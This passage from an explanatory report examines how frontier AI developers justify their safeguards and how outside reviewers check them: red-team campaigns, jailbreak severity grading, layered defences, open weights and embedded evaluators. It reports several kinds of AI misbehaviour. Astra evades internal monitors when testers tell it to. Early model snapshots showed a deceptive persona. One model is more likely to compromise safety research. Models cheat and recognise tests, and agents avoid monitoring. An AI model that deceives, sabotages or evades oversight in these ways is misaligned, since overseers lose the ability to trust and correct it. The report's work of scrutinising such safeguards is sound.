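The harm from a bypass depends on how long it keeps working. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people a month would attempt an attack with the unguarded model, each with a 1% chance of success. A bypass that all of them can use for a month leads to 0.2 expected successes, and one that the company fixes in three days leads to 0.02. Clymer and colleagues assume a repair time of one month, which they call an arbitrary stand-in. In their example, the developer has to show that the risk would stay below its limit even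 if the safeguards suddenly stopped working and took that long to fix. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as a way to tie test results to release decisions. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the deployment.

The last part of the argument is the residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards are in place. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes the residual catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 as "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic deserves credit for saying that the risk is not negligible, but a reader can't tell how much harm the company would tolerate.

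### When layers fail together

Companies often argue that several imperfect layers make a strong defence. Suppose that refusal training fails to stop 5% of misuse attempts, a classifier misses 4%, and account monitoring acts too late in 25%. These numbers are invented. If the failures are independent, the share of attempts that gets past all three is:

0.05 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

Now suppose the layers share a weakness that 1% of attempts exploit. Each layer could still have the same failure rate as before when tested alone, but the combined failure rate would be about 20 times higher.

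| How the failures are related | Share of attempts that gets past every layer | Expected number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| A shared weakness defeats all three layers in 1% of attempts | About 1% | About 10 |
| The other two layers fail whenever the classifier does | 4% | 40 |

The real risk can be even higher, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Someone who discovers the shared weakness will use it every time, and may tell others. An average over 1,000 attempts is then a poor guide to how later attacks will turn out.

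Developers can make shared failures less likely by building the layers differently. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Developers can also attack the complete system, which may reveal weaknesses that separate tests of each layer would miss.

Vetted access is another way for several safeguards to fail together, because it relaxes several restrictions at once. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit under its standard safeguards, but 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders. A criminal who took over a trusted account would gain most of that added capability. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to use stronger account security. Daybreak Blue also keeps some limits. Under it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader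 set of advanced cyber requests.

### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

For each release of its September model, Anthropic needed a different argument that its safeguards were adequate. The argument for Fable 5.1, the public version, depends on safeguards that block dangerous requests, while the argument for Mythos 5.1 depends more on choosing the right users. Vetted life scientists could get looser biology safeguards at release, and Anthropic planned to offer looser cyber safeguards to vetted security professionals later.

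When Fable's classifiers flag a cyber request, most versions of the product pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber ability tests, so the company concluded that Fable gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. This argument avoids the need to estimate how much harm the stronger model could do. But it holds for attackers only if the classifiers also withstand deliberate attempts to evade them, which ordinary ability tests do not include.

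Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the safeguards. They did not get a working exploit from Fable alone or find a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across many kinds of harmful request. In four sessions they did get a working exploit, each time because a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable, but a direct comparison would be better evidence.

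Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both dual-use.

These results are good evidence that the safeguards have no easy bypass, but weaker evidence that they would stop a patient attacker, since 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person. Even the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues spends longer than that on an attempt, though with less skill than professional testers.

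Anthropic's claim that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is also narrower than it sounds. In its proposed scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic grades severity from 0 to 4, and only level 4 is critical. Low, medium and high severity jailbreaks could all exist without making the claim false. The grade depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
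- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A powerful technique that only a trusted researcher knows gets no points for the last item, so its grade could rise if the technique leaked. Anthropic can raise a grade above the calculated level, for instance if it has no quick way to fix the problem, but cannot lower it below that level.

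A jailbreak's severity grade can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in 2021. This would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect it. Measuring what an attacker gains makes sense, but it means that a jailbreak's grade can fall because rival models have improved, even if Anthropic's safeguards haven't.

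Anthropic had already needed to fix a bypass of the safeguards on its previous model, Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the finding, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

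Anthropic considered the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong. But the new classifier interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The episode is a poor guide to normal repair times. Fable 5 was offline for most of it, so attackers could not use the bypass while Anthropic worked on the fix.

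### Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards were adequate for Astra, a model it had found to be above its highest cyber threshold. In the tests behind that finding, OpenAI's experts gave Astra no ideas of their own. Astra's attack on a browser took 29 hours, but the copy it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Its attack on an operating system took at most 12 hours.

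But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. A model can reach the Critical threshold by developing attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI could probably have argued for a lower rating. By choosing the higher one, it accepted a heavier burden of proof for its safeguards.

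In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI names two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious person could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI relied on stronger refusal training, classifiers, account enforcement, limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and a stricter refusal setting for accounts that seemed risky. To guard against unauthorised actions, it relied mainly on training the model to respect restrictions, backed by a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Unauthorised actions are a danger even if no customer ever uses the model, so OpenAI needed safeguards during development too.

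The case for the misuse safeguards rests largely on how hard OpenAI and others tried to break them. Part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run the model under attack, not counting the attacking models. Cyber jailbreaks that had worked on earlier systems produced no successful exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used. Four private testing companies could see which safeguard layer had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. This makes the testing companies' results less reassuring, because it shows that a capable team could miss a real weakness.

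OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find. The case for accepting some jailbreaks is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI reasons that an attacker in biology needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one leaked answer matters less. In cybersecurity, one working exploit for widely used software could do great damage.

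The safeguards against unauthorised actions have a different weakness. The monitor works alongside the model instead of approving each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to. Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions in OpenAI's tests, but if that good behaviour were itself deceptive, the alignment training and the monitor could fail together.

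OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient for release even though it expected them to slow or stop some legitimate work. A more detailed internal report informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and its leadership's decision. In its public explanation, OpenAI does not put a number on the remaining risk it considers acceptable.

A reader also can't easily tell whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is better protected, because the two companies used different attacks and graded them differently. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report published by the research organisation GovAI.

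### Models with public weights

These arguments assume that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and most of the layers of safeguards no longer apply. Users decide whether to run a classifier, the developer can't see their conversations or ban them, and protecting the weights from theft no longer helps.

Refusal training is part of the model, so it does come with the download, but users can weaken it by training the model further. Developers already produce versions without refusals for their own tests. If a weakness appears, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have. A closed model's safety case might have to cover a month without working safeguards, but a public model's has to cover every month that the model remains useful to an attacker.

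A developer that wants to publish weights therefore needs another kind of argument. It could claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, perhaps because the developer removed the relevant material from the training data. Tests of this below-threshold claim should include attempts to restore the ability through further training. The developer could also argue that the model adds little to what people can already get. With this argument, as with other arguments by comparison, a developer can miss a gradual increase in risk.

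A third argument is that public models help society withstand attacks. Clymer and colleagues mention it but leave it outside their safety case. The AI Security Institute gives the example of strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The argument is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix software flaws, sometimes within days. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

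## How outsiders check a claim

Anyone with the right hardware can test a model whose weights are public. The strongest frontier models are closed, so external reviewers (people or organizations outside the company that examine a claim or its evidence) can check only as much as the developer allows. Some see only the published document. Others see private evidence, run their own tests, or work in the developer's offices for months. Reviewers with more access can catch more kinds of mistakes, but access usually comes with a contract about what they may publish.

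### Reading the public document

Readers can check whether a company's conclusions follow from the evidence it publishes, and in 2025 they often did not. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies rarely explained why their results meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 model scored close to the maximum on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded, without explaining why, that o3 was below its High threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not how people scored on them or what score would have changed its conclusion.

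Readers can also spot weak elicitation if someone else has run the same test. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought Meta's tests had not ruled out that its model was dangerous, but didn't think it actually was.

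In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They used STREAM, a checklist of what a company should report about its chemical and biological tests so that outside specialists can interpret them. Its items include the exact model version, a sample question and a comparison with human experts. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately, then settled their differences with the third author. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

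The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit. The best-documented test for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test but 8 of 22 for another. A report that combined the best practices of all three would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, so the companies could have improved a lot by copying each other. No company met the other seven. None printed a sample question, gave full details of its elicitation, or said what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

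The question format and the expert baseline can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. Those equal scores suggest no progress, but when SecureBio tested both models in its harder recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after OpenAI's report came out. When Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results with expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the rest.

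STREAM grades how tests are reported, so a company could get full marks for documenting a bad test. The three reports also predate STREAM. Reporting has since improved in some ways. For example, Anthropic published the score it would consider notable on each biological test for Mythos 5.1.

In mid-2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports worrying results beneath reassuring headlines. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. CAISS found similar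 declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

A ratio like "seven times" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a very different response than a rise from 5% to 35%. But CAISS's complaint was about emphasis, which readers can judge by reading the card closely. CAISS also pointed out a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user.

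CAISS could not check the scores themselves. Several of the strongest scores depended on Anthropic's own testing software, very large computing budgets, or settings that customers can't use. When CAISS published its analysis, both models were offline because of the US export order, so customers could not rerun even the simple tests. Anyone with only the document has to trust that the numbers are right and that the company has not left out a test that went badly.

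### Reviewing the argument with private evidence

A reviewer who can question the company's staff has a better chance of finding what the document leaves out. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR read the unredacted report and a critical draft review by an Anthropic team that stress-tests safety arguments. It also received sample data from the company's alignment tests. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on.

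METR asked some follow-up questions that a reader of the public version would never have thought to ask. It asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had seen in early snapshots of the model, and how Anthropic had dealt with it. It asked how much training might have affected the model's written reasoning, since a model that learns to write acceptable reasoning may hide its other reasoning. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

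An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime. The fixes improve the final report, but they also mean the public sees an argument that the reviewer has already helped to correct. Readers can at least see from METR's counts how much correction it needed.

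METR could also read the redacted text. Without a reviewer who has read both versions, the public can't tell whether a company has removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR found the redactions small and reasonable, mostly covering how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR's own conclusion relied on one redacted passage, about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, so METR asked Anthropic to summarise it. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

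Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's main disagreement was that the model might not need to, because it could do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing anything down, and the tests would not necessarily reveal it. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion.

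In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the original sent on February 11 and a revision from March 3. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and advised people to read the first because it covers the original report. Readers can therefore distinguish what Anthropic argued on its own from what it argued after receiving criticism.

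In the first of these reviews, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that Opus 4.6 had recognised some of the alignment tests as tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but it isn't available to someone reviewing a model before release or one used only inside the company.

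Reviews of this kind still depend on honest answers. METR chose the questions, but Anthropic's employees supplied the replies and the sample data, and a company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so. By contrast, the engineers who reviewed DeepMind's scheming case got no reply from the developer.

### Running independent tests

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitates a company's well-protected network, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every run that finished, doing original security research in the process. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

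The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cyberattack. The results add some useful evidence because earlier tests of Astra by OpenAI and the security company Irregular had conflicted. However, the models had some advantages in the institute's test, since nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The institute also tested the models with safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

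An outside tester who has watched a model complete a task needs little trust in the developer to accept the result. If the model fails, the tester can learn something from the failure only by trusting that the developer supplied its strongest version with working tools.

Testing before release gives the developer time to act on what a tester finds. For example, SecureBio found that a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, and OpenAI replaced it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of scheming, long unsupervised tasks, laboratory planning and hacking.

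The terms of outside testing can be strict. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a version without guardrails, access to the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a safety questionnaire. In return, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. The report includes unflattering material, such as the model's cheating, so OpenAI evidently did not insist on a good review, but readers can't know whether it would have approved a more critical one.

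METR has also tested models that were not being prepared for public release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot to assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

Government testers, unlike private ones, don't need a developer's goodwill to stay in business. In the United States, the job belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department renamed it from the "AI Safety Institute" in 2025 and asked it to make voluntary testing agreements with developers. It works mainly on national security, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the abilities of foreign models. Its mandate is to measure and advise, and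 it can't approve or block a release. In 2026 the newsletter Transformer criticized official testing in general in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, and reported that CAISI was about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

Tests of a model's behaviour are harder to run from outside than tests of its ability. The UK institute places a model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant and looks for attempts to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It also measures whether the model can distinguish the simulation from real use, which matters more for outside testers because they usually have no records of real work for comparison.

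Another limitation is that most outside tests happen late. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually received the finished model shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using it internally for a long time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught them. How much harm a model can do also depends on the company around it, including whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning, and nobody can test those things by prompting the model.

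### Working inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Outside evaluators who work inside a company are called embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants independent evaluators to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Six people from METR now have company computers and desks. In a Japanese news report on the arrangement, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) describes their access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

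OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and describes work by four organisations. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models have tried to subvert their developers' control, or that training encouraged them to. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

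| Arrangement | Size or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's risk team has | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
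| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners but feared it was retreating from the promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in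 which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found that plausible. Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than the shortness of the visit. Transluce will study at least one such model, and the public knows least about models that OpenAI has not released. If Transluce finds something alarming in that model, it can include the finding in the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not in the public report. Disputes about access and redactions can also go to that committee.

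Apollo Research has a different restriction and can't publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but it also lets the company block publication of awkward ones. If OpenAI refuses to attest, however, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. Transluce has similar rights and will report which of its requests OpenAI declined.

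Financial conflicts of interest are less of a problem than one might expect for two of the evaluators. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, and Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

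Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Such vetting gives the company under examination a say in who examines it, but some vetting is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR itself in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

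METR's earlier visits show what inside access can uncover. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the exercise began, which testing the finished model could not have revealed.

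Even embedded evaluators have to take some things on trust. They may not know which documents to ask for, and much of what they see comes through the company's own logging and search tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### Four levels of assurance

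"Independently reviewed" could describe any of these checks, from an afternoon reading the system card to months in the company's offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can tell readers how much confidence a review deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
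| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risk across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2, since METR can look beyond a single model and doesn't depend only on what Anthropic chooses to send. Transluce's pilot is nearer to AAL-1. It provides much more private information than a public document does, but it covers only one part of OpenAI's work and lasts six weeks. Neither arrangement would reliably expose a company that tried to deceive its reviewers.

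Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model. They recommend standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a nonprofit body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain from demand for audits, although the proposed oversight body would constrain those organisations.

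An audit also needs a claim precise enough to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) centres its design on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims, and warns that embedding will achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, wants the evidence itself to be public, because a field can't develop standards if everyone has to rely on private judgements.

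### Whether METR is a meaningful check

METR appears in nearly all of these arrangements, so much depends on whether it can hold a company to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it can't, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The article appeared on September 16, soon after Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

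Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rules applied.

METR's terms address the financial part of this objection well. METR says it is funded mostly by donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need Anthropic's money. It would, however, miss the free access to the companies' models, which it uses heavily. None of this addresses friendships. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest,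 whereas an accounting firm would have to take the conflicted person off the job.

METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic is some evidence of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR accepted that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. But METR has never disputed the overall verdict in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage and misalignment reports, so nobody has seen how either side would behave if it did.

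The objection about staff is still reasonable. METR lists 27 technical staff, who also do research and assess other companies. Six of its people are now at Anthropic, where one search for security incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. A team of that size can sample transcripts and ask good questions, but Anthropic's employees and software must do most of the searching. The new funding may allow METR to hire, but it takes time to find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them.

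Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. METR can't stop a release or fine anyone, and Anthropic could withdraw its voluntary commitment, while a bank can't opt out of supervision. But METR can tell the public what it thinks, and its ability to do so has grown since Gyges wrote. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument under older terms that let the company veto the whole review. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no such veto over the embedded team's conclusions.

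A company can remove the evidence for an outside reviewer's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers learned METR's verdict but had to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind it, which makes METR's friendships and staffing matter more.

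## Worked example: Anthropic's claim about automated AI research in 2026

The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report was about how much AI is speeding up AI development. In February 2026, Anthropic said the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In November, it told prospective shareholders that it might be about to reach its own threshold for automated research, and at least one well-informed reader thought it already had.

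### The staff survey

In its February Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's models had mastered most of its tests of independent research, so the evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

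In May, METR examined the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone.

Anthropic's sentence about the participants was inaccurate. Five of the 16 had at first given the model better odds than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been considering a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.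 METR published a second version of its review expecting Anthropic to correct this.

Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

The wording of the survey may also have influenced employees' answers. They could see from its title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

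METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubted that employees could judge this well, because its randomised trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers about AI's effect on people's work.

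METR called the small sample a minor problem, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers. In their first answers, five of the 16 (31%) gave the model at least an even chance. The 95% confidence interval is 11% to 59%, so the share among all the researchers could be more than half. The fifteen final answers were all "unlikely", which puts the 95% upper bound on that share at 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%.

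A larger survey would narrow those ranges, but it would still measure only what employees believe. If every researcher at Anthropic had thought there was a 30% chance that the model could do the job, a survey of all of them would have produced a unanimous "unlikely", even though a 30% chance is not very low.

METR also found a gap in the case Anthropic made, which was that progress could become dramatically faster without full automation if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. No survey about replacing researchers could have filled this gap. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

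METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and some results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's research. These helped, but METR did not consider them sufficient. It recommended that Anthropic report early signs of acceleration, such as changes in the efficiency of its algorithms.

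### Twice the old rate of progress

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 defines the threshold for automated AI research in two ways, and meeting either is enough. The first is that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has two conditions:

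- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions to the research.
- It is plausible that this doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity, so that if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

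"Double" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress counts as double if a single year brings that much.

This requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. If computing power still grows threefold in the year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in writing code would not show that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast.

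The rate of progress has to be double Anthropic's fastest sustained rate, which is stricter than doubling its average. The wording is looser in letting Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, and in requiring only that AI be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

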